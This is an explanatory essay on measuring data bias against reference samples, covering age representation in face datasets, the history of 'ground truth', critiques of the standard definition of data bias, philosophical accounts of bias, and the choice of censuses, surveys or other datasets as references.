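# Data bias measured against a reference sample, and the question of ground truth

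## What it means to measure data bias against a reference sample

Data bias, in the statistical sense, is a systematic mismatch between a body of data and the people, things or events it should represent. It matters to anyone who builds or audits machine-learning systems (programs that learn their behaviour from examples), because such a system tends to do worse on whatever its examples left out. People usually look for data bias by comparing the data in use with a second body of data, or a set of published figures, that they trust more. Statistical bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, according to a note in NIST's *bias (statistical)*, an entry in a forensic glossary on the US standards agency's website.

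### An example: older people in face datasets

Engineers use face datasets, which are collections of photographs, to train and test software that recognises people or estimates traits such as their age. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) asked whether such datasets include older adults in proportion to their numbers in the population. They compared the documentation of 92 datasets with the 2010 US census, in which 13.0% of people were 65 or older and 1.9% were 85 or older. Only five of the datasets explicitly covered anyone over 65, and only one covered anyone over 85. Convenience probably explains part of this, since a quarter of the documents that mentioned age described recruiting undergraduates.

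In this example, each face dataset is a *working sample*, the data in use whose bias is in question. The census is the *reference sample*, a term that also covers published distributions. The *target population* is the people, things or events that the data should stand for, and *representativeness* is how well a sample matches that population in the respects that matter for a stated purpose. The *gap* is the measured difference between the working sample and the reference. A gap does not show which of the two is wrong. It becomes a *distortion* only when someone attributes it to the working sample, assuming that the reference is closer to what the data should show.

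Of the 92 datasets, 68 came with no information about age, so nobody can compute an age gap for them from the documentation, and some may contain plenty of older faces. Only the Iranian Face Database came with a detailed breakdown for its older subjects. It has photographs of 616 people, about 7.5% of them over 60. That is below the 13.0% in the US census, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A US census is not the natural reference for Iranian subjects, and the database's older group starts at 61, while the census figure starts at 65.

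The reference also changes over time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) estimates that 64.6 million of 341.8 million U.S. residents, or 18.9%, were 65 or older in July 2025. An unchanged dataset that matched the 2010 census exactly would now fall almost six points short. If the software is for users everywhere, the American figure is the wrong reference. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) puts the world share at 10.5% for 2025. A collection with 10.5% older faces would match that share but fall more than eight points below the U.S. figure.

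### Random and systematic error

Suppose a developer photographs 100 people picked at random from the 2025 US population. The share aged 65 or older will rarely match the population's 18.9% exactly. In about two-thirds of such samples, it will be within four percentage points of that figure, above or below. With 10,000 people, that margin shrinks to about 0.4 points. Statisticians call this variation random error, and a larger sample reduces it.

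Now suppose the developer recruits on a campus where 2% of the people are over 65. Roughly 2% of the faces in a hundred photographs will be older, and in ten thousand photographs the share will be very close to 2%. The shortfall of about 17 points remains because it is a systematic error, caused by the way people get into the sample. More recruiting on the same campus makes it worse in one respect, since the wrong answer looks more precise.

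More data therefore reduces random error but not systematic error. To address systematic error, the developer has to change how people enter the sample or correct the result with knowledge from outside it. A reference sample supplies that knowledge.

### The 2019 definition and its ancestors

In *Social Data*, a review of research that relies on the traces people leave on social media and similar platforms, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019) define data bias as "a systematic distortion in the sampled data that compromises its representativeness". Many writers on data now use this definition. The word "systematic" rules out random error. They also warn against expecting more data to help, quoting Harford's remark that the problems of small data do not vanish in big data but "get worse".

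They add that researchers often evaluate data bias by comparing a sample with reference samples from other sources or contexts, and they conclude that bias is relative. In one of their examples, a researcher studies adults on Twitter who say they live in the UK in order to learn about all adults in the UK. Researchers often don't know how the first group relates to the second. Earlier work had found that men and city dwellers were over-represented on Twitter, while women tended to be over-represented on Pinterest. A surplus of men is a problem for a claim about the whole country, but it need not be for a claim about how people behave on Twitter, because Twitter's users are then the target population.

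Ho and Beyan (2020), in *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle*, a guide for practitioners, repeat this wording almost exactly and likewise recommend comparison with several samples from different contexts. Their example shows how easily the reference can be left out. They cite two face datasets in which 86.2% and 79.6% of the subjects have light skin, but they don't say what the share should be. Without that figure, the percentages don't measure a gap. They look lopsided because readers assume a reference without noticing.

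The idea is more than a century old. Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, traces the modern meanings of "bias" to the game of bowls, in which players roll balls whose slight asymmetry makes them curve. Statisticians adopted the word around 1900. The earliest uses listed in MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)* are Bowley's "biased errors" of 1897 and the "biased sample" in Yule's textbook of 1911. Yule meant a sample that would fail to include the right proportions even in the long run.

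Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the example of investigators who collected household budgets from working-class families. Their sample almost certainly under-represented the poorest families, who often could not keep the necessary accounts. The investigators could tell the direction of the error from how the returns came in, but it was almost impossible to tell its size because they had nothing outside the sample to compare it with.

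The definition closest to the 2019 wording is in the dictionary of the International Statistical Institute, which goes back to Kendall and Buckland's *A dictionary of statistical terms* (1957). The 2003 edition, as the ecological research centre NCEAS reproduces it in an online glossary, defines bias as something that "deprives a statistical result of representativeness by systematically distorting it". It contrasts this with random error, which can skew a single result but evens out over many. The Institute attributes bias to a *result*, such as an average or a percentage, whereas Olteanu and colleagues attribute it to the *data*. The older usage has an advantage, because a result always answers some question, while people can call a dataset biased without saying for what. The newer definition's mention of representativeness makes up for this only if whoever applies it names the target population.

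The second part of the dictionary entry defines the bias of an estimator, and it refers to a true value. An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess about a population. Its bias is the difference between its mathematical expectation (the average of its guesses over all the samples one might draw) and the true value it estimates. On the campus above, the rule "take the share of older faces in the sample" has an expectation of 2%, so if the true share is 18.9%, the bias is minus 16.9 points. When Aronson compared earlier definitions of bias from statistics, epidemiology and sociology, truth was the second most common theme, after systematicity. The 2019 definition doesn't mention a true value, and whether it still needs one is disputed.

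### Two uses of "ground truth"

*Ground truth* is the usual name for the values that people treat as correct when they judge data or train and test a model. The term can mean a population's true distribution, such as the real share of people over 65, or the correct label of a single item, such as the real age of the woman in one photograph. Park and colleagues use the second sense when they write of a subject's "ground-truth age". Of the 24 datasets with some information on age, 58% recorded it from the subjects in person, 21% inferred it from dates of birth and the dates of the pictures, and 13% used annotators' guesses from appearance. Such guesses can be wrong in a consistent direction. Park and colleagues cite a finding that crowdworkers were more likely to rate men's faces "young" and women's faces "old".

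Either kind of truth can fail while the other holds. Suppose exactly 18.9% of the subjects in a dataset are 65 or older, matching the US population. If annotators label one in four of those subjects as younger and make no other mistakes, the recorded share drops to about 14%. A comparison with the census then shows a gap of nearly five points, even though the dataset contains the correct share of older people. The developer would need to correct the labels rather than photograph more older people.

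The term "ground truth" came to machine learning from remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, and it originally had a literal meaning there. In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) found it in an 1833 poem, where it meant a fundamental truth, and then in American intelligence papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964, where it meant the actual conditions on the terrain below the aircraft. By 1965, civilian scientists in remote sensing were applying it to surface observations used to calibrate their instruments.

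In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer noted that the term "ground truth" had already fallen into disfavour, partly because errors in collection had sometimes made the "truth" false. He preferred "surface observations". The term spread anyway, and Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with it in the title, abstract or keywords, and more than 27,000 in other disciplines, mostly computer science and engineering. These fields overlap in work such as the automatic mapping of land from satellite images. *Accounting for training data error in machine learning applied to Earth observations* (Elmes et al., 2020) describes how researchers train mapping models on data they collect in the field, outlines they trace over detailed images, or older datasets.

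An observer in a wheat field is closer to the wheat than a satellite is, which is a good reason to believe the observer. People later applied the term "ground truth" to cases where that reason is missing, but still treated it as authoritative. For example, an annotator who guesses a stranger's age from a photograph has no better view of the person than the software does.

The reason does not always hold, even for measurements made on the ground. Woodhouse accepts the term "ground truth" for crop mapping, where a field either is wheat or is not, but otherwise treats it as a colloquialism for what measurement standards call an "accepted reference value". He describes a study in Greenland by Ryan and colleagues, who compared weather station and satellite readings of albedo, the proportion of sunlight that a surface reflects. Each station covered at most 346 square metres, while each satellite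 pixel covered about 214,000. Using a drone, the researchers found that the stations overstated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. Scientists had often wrongly blamed the satellite for such discrepancies because they took the station's readings as the truth. Foody writes in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* that analysts typically assume their ground data are perfect, and that this assumption is rarely valid.

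### The procedure in outline

A careful comparison has six steps. The analyst states the claim that the data have to support, chooses a target population and a reference that fits it, and measures the gap. Then they check the reference itself, followed by the categories and labels that the data and the reference use. They decide what to do about the gap only after these checks, and report it together with the choices behind it.

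Critics object that this procedure assumes a true state of affairs from which data can depart. They hold, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, that people construct every ground truth through choices they could have made differently. They make this objection most strongly about social categories, such as race and gender, and about labels on which competent people disagree.

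## Does the definition assume an absolute truth?

The 2019 definition describes data bias as a "systematic distortion", which suggests that the data could have been undistorted. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) object that this wording assumes an absolute truth, meaning one correct distribution or label that does not depend on anyone's purpose or on who does the classifying. The objection is part of a broader argument that talk of bias hides questions of power, but it can be judged separately.

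### The objection, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. By definition, data bias is a systematic distortion, which people measure by comparing a working sample with reference samples.
2. A distortion needs something undistorted, so the definition presupposes "an absolute truth value in data".
3. Data never represent an absolute truth, because people produce them through social relations that are subjective and unequal.
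4. The definition therefore rests on a false assumption, and so do attempts to "debias" data.

It is hard to deny that a distortion needs some standard. Stafford, in *good bias*, makes the same point about psychology, where researchers can identify a bias in people's judgement only by assuming a standard that the judgement fails to meet. When a gambler expects tails after four heads in a row, the standard is probability theory, which still gives tails a 50% chance. But a standard need not be an absolute truth. A bad photocopy of a dragon drawing is distorted compared with the original drawing, even though dragons don't exist. Miceli and colleagues would need a separate argument to get from "something undistorted" to "an absolute truth", and they don't give one.

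The critics are right, however, that some researchers assume an absolute truth, whether or not the paper they quote does. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on verification in AI design, treats data as biased when the patterns a model takes from them "do not authentically exist within the system" that the data describe. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) defines bias as systematic error and adds that people should eliminate every such error, which makes sense only if something counts as correct. Miceli and colleagues find the same assumption in research on crowdworkers, who label data online for small payments. They argue that much of this research starts from the premise that data should represent an absolute ground truth and treats the workers' own judgement as a threat to it.

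### The wording in 2016 and 2019

Miceli and colleagues cite an early version of the paper, which Olteanu and colleagues posted in December 2016. They quote it as defining data bias as "a systematic distortion in the data", measured by "contrasting a working data sample with reference samples". The 2019 article has "sampled data" instead of "data", and "comparing a data sample" instead of "contrasting a working data sample". The word "sampled" makes the definition slightly clearer, because a sample is drawn from a larger population, and the obvious reading of "distortion" is a departure from that population.

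The 2019 definition also ends with the words "that compromises its representativeness", which are missing from the critics' quotation. These words were probably in the 2016 version too, because Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018) included them when quoting it in *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*. (They also wrote "systemic" for "systematic", most likely by mistake.) Miceli and colleagues seem to have stopped quoting halfway through the definition.

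The missing half matters because it points to a target population. A reader who sees only "a systematic distortion in the data" has to guess what the data distort, and could easily guess "the truth".

Two other remarks in the 2019 article fit poorly with the idea of an absolute truth. Olteanu and colleagues write that data bias is "rather a *relative* concept", citing a measure of bias in search engines, and that whether a dataset is biased depends "fundamentally on the goals of the researcher(s)". The quotations from the 2016 version do not show whether it contained these remarks, so it would be unfair to accuse the critics, who cited that version, of ignoring them there. But the 2019 article had been available for some time when the critics published in 2022.

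### From a difference to a distortion

The definition is still open to a narrower objection. Comparing data with a reference sample shows that the two differ, but not that the data are distorted. Treating the difference as a distortion requires a further assumption, which can be stated exactly.

Suppose that W is the share of older people in a working sample, R is their share in the reference, and T is the share the data should show for the stated purpose. The gap is W − R, and the distortion is W − T. They are related by

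W − R = (W − T) − (R − T).

The last term is the reference's own error. The gap equals the distortion only if that error is zero, which is a strong assumption about any real reference. For many purposes, the weaker assumption that R is closer to T than W is will suffice. T then lies on R's side of the midpoint between R and W, so the distortion has the same direction as the gap and is more than half its size.

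For example, suppose older faces make up 10.9% of a collection and 18.9% of the reference, a gap of eight points. If the reference is closer to the correct share, that share is above the midpoint of 14.9%, and the collection falls short by more than four points. An analyst can conclude this without knowing the correct share. But if the correct share is 11%, nearly all of the same eight-point gap comes from the reference, and adjusting the collection towards 18.9% will make it worse.

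*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) gives a formula in which this extra assumption is easy to spot. Attributes of a dataset, such as age or sex, count as biased if

D(P_obs, P_exp) > θ,

where P_obs is their observed distribution, P_exp is the expected one, D is a measure of the distance between distributions, and θ is a threshold that the analyst sets in advance. The assumption is in the word "expected". Three of the four distances that the catalog suggests give the same number if the two distributions change places, so the number cannot show which distribution is at fault. The catalog accordingly treats bias as an "error indicator", a sign of a possible problem that takes context and judgement to confirm.

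### Three readings of "distortion"

A claim that data are biased means different things depending on what the data are supposed to have departed from. There are at least three possibilities, and the strength of Miceli and colleagues' objection differs for each.

Critics attack the reading of bias as departure from an absolute truth, and they largely succeed. *The Gold in Bias* shows why this reading is hard to sustain even for someone who believes in facts. Its definition covers patterns that do not exist in the real system, yet the paper traces such patterns partly to "historical inequities", many of which do exist in the real system. If employers in some industry rarely hired women, a record with few women in it is accurate. Anyone who calls that record biased must be measuring it against how hiring ought to have gone, which may be a good standard but isn't a pattern in the system.

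**Bias can mean departure from a target that the purpose of the analysis determines.** *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased* (2026), an article by HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human rights violations, gives the simplest version of this reading. It defines bias as "systematic differences between the population and the sample we observe", where the population is whichever one the analyst wants to learn about. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to estimate how common dyslexia is by counting writing errors on social media. A spell-checker on the platform removes some of the errors, which distorts the data for that purpose, but the corrected posts are the right data for studying the text that the platform's readers see. Unrepresentative data can also work well for comparisons within the sample, even when they are bad for generalising beyond it, according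 to *Nonrepresentative*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research with digital data.

The objection does not refute this reading. An analyst who says that a sample underrepresents older people relative to the US population in 2025 assumes that the population has some age distribution, but not that it is the right target for everyone or that 65 is the natural age at which to draw a line. Critics can still ask who chose the target and by what right. That is a serious question about a particular choice, but it gives no reason to think that claims of bias are meaningless.

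Defining bias as difference from a named reference does not assume an absolute truth. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), which concerns language technology, describes bias as "inherently *relative*" and as the extent to which observed associations diverge from a specified reference. A translation program that exactly reproduces the patterns of its training data is unbiased relative to those data but may be biased relative to a reference taken from society.

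If the definition assumes no absolute truth, a claim of bias becomes very weak. If a campus collection is biased relative to the census, then the census is equally biased relative to the campus collection. Such a claim doesn't justify changing a dataset, because it gives no reason to prefer either one. The word "distortion" also becomes misleading, since neither is a distorted version of the other.

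Olteanu and colleagues treat the reference sometimes as a target and sometimes as a comparator. They define population biases as distortions "between" the users in a dataset and "some target population", which names a target. They define behavioural biases as distortions in what users do "across platforms or contexts", but it is unclear which platform would be undistorted. Germans on Twitter used hashtags more often than other users did, while Koreans replied to each other more. These differences are distortions only if a researcher uses one group to learn about the other. In *Biases in Research Using Social Data* (2022), a set of slides based on the article, co-author Castillo replaces "distortions" with "differences" in both definitions. "Differences" is the better word for behavioural biases, but the target reading fits data bias in general best, because representativeness needs a target.

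### No true value, or a value out of reach

The third premise of the objection, that data never represent an absolute truth, could mean either that no true value exists or that one exists but no dataset captures it. Miceli and colleagues do not separate the two meanings, and their conclusion depends on which they mean.

No one will ever know exactly how many US residents were aged 65 or older in July 2025. The Census Bureau's figure of 64.6 million is an estimate. But once the Bureau has settled who counts as a resident and on which date, there is a true number, and the estimate may differ from it. Not knowing that number is an ordinary measurement problem. As the midpoint calculation shows, an analyst can often get by with a reference that is closer to the true number than the data are.

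Names are different, because there is no truth about which names are real until someone decides what makes a name real. Miceli and colleagues begin their article with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 Facebook's algorithm failed to recognise the names of hundreds of North American Indigenous users as real, and they lost their accounts. Measuring the algorithm's error requires a rule for which names count as real. The rule could accept the name on a government document or the name a person's community uses, and each choice gives its own set of correct answers. The critics are right that no value in this case holds independently of purpose, although a judgement can still be factually wrong once somebody has stated a rule.

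Both situations can arise within one product. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, two of whom worked at Spotify, discuss voice requests for songs. If someone asks for a track called "You Da Baddest" and the software transcribes it into standard English as "You're the baddest", the search may fail. Here the correct answer is the track the listener wanted. But when some measure of the service's performance differs between groups of users, researchers struggle to tell whether the system is treating one group badly or the groups simply differ. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues write that for such questions "there is no ground truth of human experience, nor behavior".

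If bias means departure from an absolute truth, then no dataset is biased when no such truth exists, because there is nothing to depart from. Every dataset is biased to some degree if the truth exists but is out of reach. Miceli and colleagues' conclusion that "data always remains biased" therefore requires a truth that is out of reach. Yet they also describe truth as a product of social relations, which suggests that there is no absolute truth.

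They write that a dataset is always "a worldview" and that it remains biased "as such". The most charitable reading is that they are using "biased" in a new sense, perhaps to mean that every dataset embodies somebody's standpoint. That claim is plausible, but it does not contradict the definition, because a dataset can embody a standpoint and still match its target population closely.

People who share a purpose and agree on the rule sometimes still classify the same item differently. In these harder cases, there may be no fact that determines the right classification, even on the target reading. The general argument about truth doesn't show how often this happens.

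### What philosophers mean by bias

Philosophers have also asked whether bias requires a standard, and if so, what kind. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly proposes that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Johnson compares this "norm-theoretic" account with the rival functional account, which she and Louise Antony defend.

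Kelly's account supports the critics' claim that bias needs a standard but undermines their claim that the standard must be an absolute truth. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands heads half the time, and we can use that standard without believing that perfectly fair coins exist. For a dataset, the standard could be the make-up of its target population.

The account also explains how two auditors can agree on every number and disagree about bias. According to Johnson, accusing someone of bias means saying that they fail to meet the standard the accuser thinks is correct. The collection of faces discussed earlier matches the world's share of older people but falls more than eight points below the US share. An auditor who thinks the software is for the world will pass the collection, and one who thinks it is for Americans will not. Kelly would ask which standard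 is the genuine one for this software, and more measurement won't settle that question.

Some systematic departures do not seem to be biases, which is one difficulty for the definition. Johnson's example is a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical basketball referee who consistently calls the wrong foul in a certain situation, but equally often against both teams. The reviewer considers him incompetent rather than biased. Kelly defends his definition as a sharpened concept for theoretical use, which may differ from ordinary speech in marginal cases.

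Data analysts face a similar puzzle. Suppose a dataset records everyone's age as two years too high. A statistician will call this a bias, because the average age is also two years too high. In everyday speech it is just a mistake, since it favours nobody. If the dataset adds the two years only for women, everyday speakers will call it biased too. Kelly links many familiar cases of bias to breaking a rule to treat like cases alike, as the second dataset does. Comparing overall averages would reveal an error in both datasets, but only a comparison by sex would show that the second error is confined to women.

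Kelly also separates biased processes from biased outcomes, which helps in reading the 2019 definition. "Systematic" describes the process that produced the data, while a measured gap is an outcome in one sample. A fair draw can include too many or too few older people by chance, and recruiting on a campus can produce the right number by luck. So before calling a gap systematic, an analyst has to rule out chance or know something about how people entered the sample.

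The functional account defines a bias as whatever systematically steers a reasoner towards one conclusion when the evidence fits more than one, as it nearly always does. For instance, we see shaded circles on a page as bumps or hollows because we assume that light comes from above. That assumption is usually helpful, and calling it a bias in this sense does not imply a fault. Machine-learning researchers use the word in the same way when they say that a program needs an "inductive bias" to generalise from its examples.

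If this is right, bias is primarily a property of whatever draws the conclusions, and a dataset is one possible source of it. Even a dataset that perfectly matches its reference could then lead to biased conclusions. Johnson imagines MatGPT, a program that judges applicants to a mathematics programme after training on records of past successes, most of them men. If those records are entirely accurate, an auditor who compared them with the department's true history would find no gap, but the program may still learn to reject women.

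The functional account also allows a harmless reading of the claim that all data are biased, since anyone who collects data has to include some things and leave out others. But Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, and that theory has to reintroduce some standard. Kelly, replying to her in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as choices between conclusions that the evidence leaves open. Unrepresentative samples seem to support his view. The campus collection has too few older faces for software meant for the whole country, whatever anyone infers from it.

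Kelly and Berker also disagree about whether "bias" can be a neutral word. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense, as when we criticise a judge as biased, from a non-pejorative one, as when we describe a coin as biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction does not do what Kelly needs it to do, and that we should be suspicious of the idea of a non-pejorative sense. Kelly denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

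The answer affects how people interpret an audit. HRDAG maintains that in statistics "bias" only describes data, without the suggestion of malice it carries elsewhere. Olteanu and colleagues say they use the term mainly in its statistical sense but admit that the boundary with the normative sense is often hard to draw. If Berker is right, readers who take "biased" as a criticism have not misunderstood the word. An analyst who has only measured a difference would do better to call it a gap and keep "bias" for cases where they can name and defend a standard.

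### If all data are biased

If data always remain biased, as Miceli and colleagues conclude, the word "biased" may no longer distinguish one dataset from another. *A Linguistic Habit We Should Toss*, a blog post by The Perfect Response about everyday accusations of bias, accepts this consequence. It argues that people are incapable of neutral observation, so "biased" has outlived its usefulness. An audit that could only conclude that a dataset is biased would indeed be a waste of money.

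Even if every collection is biased to some degree, the term is still useful for comparing them. If one collection contains 2% older faces and another 18%, both depart from the US figure of 18.9%, the first by 16.9 percentage points and the second by 0.9. For most purposes, only the first needs attention. The threshold θ in *A Catalog of Data Errors* lets an analyst make this distinction by setting how large a departure must be to count as bias.

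Some people who use the definition start from the belief that every dataset is biased. Castillo answers "No" in a set of slides to the question of whether careful sampling can avoid all biases. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues adopt the definition alongside the principle that "any dataset is 'biased' in some way". They ask product teams to work through a checklist, judge how each bias might affect the outcome, and decide which to tackle first. Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023), in *Data Bias Management*, likewise argue that people should identify, measure and disclose bias but not always try to remove it.

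Under-representation also remains meaningful, but only if a target specifies what share the group should have. In the Facebook case, Miceli and colleagues consider the explanation that Anglo-Western names dominated the training data while names from other cultures were under-represented, and they call it "not wrong" but insufficient. If no standard for data were legitimate, that explanation would be wrong, or at least meaningless, so their own example requires something like the target reading.

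Their best reply is that a relative definition moves the problem without solving it. The target is often chosen by a company with an interest in the result, which can then certify that its data match a population it picked for its own convenience. Miceli and colleagues repeat a question that other critics have asked about "debiased" systems, "according to whom and for whom?" The target reading doesn't prevent this abuse, but it does require the company to name its target, which others can then contest. For example, someone might claim that, for software meant for US residents in 2025, a collection with 2% older faces under-represents people aged 65 or older. A critic who thinks the software should serve the whole world can dispute the choice of US residents as the target without disputing the arithmetic.

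## Choosing what the data should represent, and the reference

To name a target population, an analyst has to say what claim the data must support, and about whom. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) quotes the documentation of a dataset of brain measurements, which researchers at Tufts University in Massachusetts collected to study mental workload. The researchers write that their volunteers broadly reflect the university's students in age, race and gender, but warn that the dataset is limited in whom it represents, because most volunteers are of student age and the campus is largely white and Asian. The data may therefore be representative for a question about Tufts students but not for the same question about American adults.

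The target also needs a unit. Suppose a company sells software that unlocks phones by recognising faces. If the company claims that the software works for US residents, the target consists of residents, 18.9% of whom are 65 or older. If it claims that 99% of attempts to unlock a phone succeed, the target consists of attempts, and the share made by older people depends on how many of them own such phones and how often they use them. Both targets are reasonable, but if that share is 8%, no dataset can match both.

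### Three meanings of "representative"

People who agree on the target population still disagree about what makes a sample representative of it. Some want a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. Others want coverage, which means enough members of every group, whatever the proportions. Statisticians often use "representative" to mean that the sample was drawn at random.

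The idea of a miniature came early in the history of sampling. According to *The First Controversy*, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer told a meeting of the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that you can learn about a population without counting all of it, if you carefully choose a part that reflects the whole in miniature. He called this the "representative method".

A sample can match a population on the characteristics somebody checked and differ on the rest. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages for seven characteristics agreed with the national averages, but the districts differed badly from the country on other characteristics. Neyman (1934), in *Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this case to argue for random selection. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits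 him with showing that stratified random sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups and draws at random within each, is better than the balanced selection then in use.

Random samples still vary by chance, but on average they match the population even on characteristics nobody thought to check. The word "representative" causes confusion because it has two meanings, according to an OECD definition that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote. It may describe how someone selected a sample, or it may mean "typical in respect of certain characteristics, however chosen".

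Even a perfectly random sample can contain too few examples of a small group for machine learning. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, imagine a medical dataset for adults aged 18 to 60, of whom 5% are pregnant. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 pregnant people. That matches their share of the population but gives a model few examples to learn from, so it may make more mistakes about them than about everyone else.

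Machine learning researchers mostly think of representativeness as coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two conferences in 2021, using categories that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller worked out in 1979. They found the idea of coverage in 93 papers and the idea of a miniature in only 25. Forty-eight papers discussed selective forces, usually to admit that something other than chance had determined which data were included. Twelve claimed representativeness without justification, including one that described questions taken from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

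Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tested how the choice affects a model. They took records of 195,665 working Californians from a US Census Bureau survey and trained models to predict income from facts such as age, education and race. They trained one model on a miniature, a fifth of the training records drawn at random within 54 groups defined by age, sex and race. They trained another on a coverage sample of the same size, in which people with unusual combinations of characteristics had a higher chance of selection.

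On other Californians, the miniature gave a smaller average squared error in the logarithm of income than the coverage sample (0.79 against 0.83), and did almost exactly as well as the full training data. The coverage sample produced smaller disparities between white and Native American people. These groups made up 62.2% and 0.9% of the Californian records, so a miniature of 31,306 people contains only about 280 Native Americans. When the researchers applied the models trained on each sample to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average.

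A developer who will only serve Californians and cares about average error should therefore want the miniature. A developer who does not know where the customers will live has a reason to prefer coverage, and this situation is common in medicine. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of clinical AI studies in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients.

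The two aims also conflict mathematically. One measure of coverage is entropy, −Σ sₖ ln sₖ, where sₖ is the share of group k in the sample. Entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares, and for the nine race categories in the Californian data that maximum is 2.20. The miniature scored 1.18 and the coverage sample 1.82. Because the groups have unequal shares of the population, any sample that approaches 2.20 has to depart from those shares.

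Each meaning of "representative" requires different evidence. To test whether the working sample is a miniature of the population, the analyst compares its group shares with those in a reference. To test for coverage, the analyst needs a list of groups and a minimum number for each, and the reference shares hardly matter. A reference sample cannot establish that a draw was random, because that depends on how people or items got into the data.

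### Censuses, surveys and records

A *census* tries to count everyone, so it has little or no sampling error and gives usable figures even for small groups and areas. But it asks few questions, goes out of date between rounds, and misses some people. A *register*, such as a list of residents or taxpayers, is often more current, but an authority keeps it for its own purposes, so it contains the people the authority deals with, sorted by the authority's definitions. Thomsen and Zhang (2023) write that official statisticians long distrusted such records and now accept them, although few statistical concepts exist for judging them.

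A *probability survey* gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection. It can cover things that no authority records, such as how often people talk to a voice assistant. But it has sampling error, and many of the people selected never reply. *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023) lists the growing imperfections and costs of such surveys among the reasons researchers increasingly use samples without known chances of selection. Researchers then adjust these samples to agree with outside population figures. An analyst who uses an adjusted survey as the reference should find out which figures it was adjusted to. If the survey organisation weighted the answers to match the census on age, comparing the data's ages with the survey's only repeats the comparison with the census.

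Sometimes the analyst can get the *complete record* from which a sample came, such as every application an employer received in a year. This is the best possible reference for questions about that record, since any gap between the two must come from how someone picked the sample. However, the record itself can leave people out. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the Californian data their "full census", which is accurate when judging the samples they drew from it. But the data are a survey extract limited to people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100 in the past year, so they don't represent all Californians and would be useless for studying unemployment.

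When they have no better reference, analysts very often use *another dataset* of the same kind. It usually has the same format and variables as the working sample, which a census rarely does, so the analyst can compare the texts or images themselves. But its makers collected it for their own reasons, so it may be no closer to the target than the working sample.

### A reference chosen for convenience

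In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a set of multiple-choice logic questions for testing language models (programs that process and produce text). They wanted to show that their questions have less "distribution bias" than earlier sets. They write that the exact distribution of logic questions that a fair test might include is unknown, so they settled for a looser requirement that the wording of a good test be diverse and resemble general text such as Wikipedia.

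They counted how often each word occurred in a random sample of Simple English Wikipedia and in each set of questions. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each set's word distribution and Wikipedia's, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. Their own set scored 1.87, and five earlier sets built on formal logic scored between 2.77 and 6.28. The researchers concluded that their set was the least biased of the six.

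Chung and colleagues measured how far each set's vocabulary is from Wikipedia's. That is worth knowing, since one of the earlier sets uses only 47 different words. But the result is weak evidence of whether a set of questions is a good sample of logical problems. Two further sets, ReClor and LogiQA2, were even closer to Wikipedia, at 1.44 and 1.32, and would be the best logic tests if closeness were a sign of quality. Yet Chung and colleagues criticise both as tests of logic, because the language model GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on them when told not to reason logically. The new questions also join sentences in deliberately counterintuitive ways, which encyclopedia writers rarely do.

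Chung and colleagues describe the measurement as approximate, but calling the gap a bias would still require an argument that Wikipedia is close to what a logic test should contain.

### A pool of comparable sources

When no single reference is trustworthy, an analyst can combine several. Abbe Mowshowitz and Akira Kawaguchi proposed this for search engines in 2002. No one knows which web pages a perfectly fair engine would return for a query, so they used the results of many engines instead. In *Measuring search engine bias* (2005), they define the fair distribution for a query as the one that a collection of engines produces, and an engine's bias as the degree to which its own results deviate from that distribution.

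A small example shows how the calculation can go. Three engines each return three pages for the same query:

| Engine | Pages returned |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 5, 6 |

The analyst builds the pool by counting how often each page appears, which is three times for page 1, twice for page 2, and once for each of the other four. The analyst writes these counts as a list (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and each engine's results as a list of ones and zeros, then scores the engine's deviation as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is a standard measure of similarity that equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no pages in common. A and B both score 0.16 and C scores 0.30, so C is the most biased by this measure.

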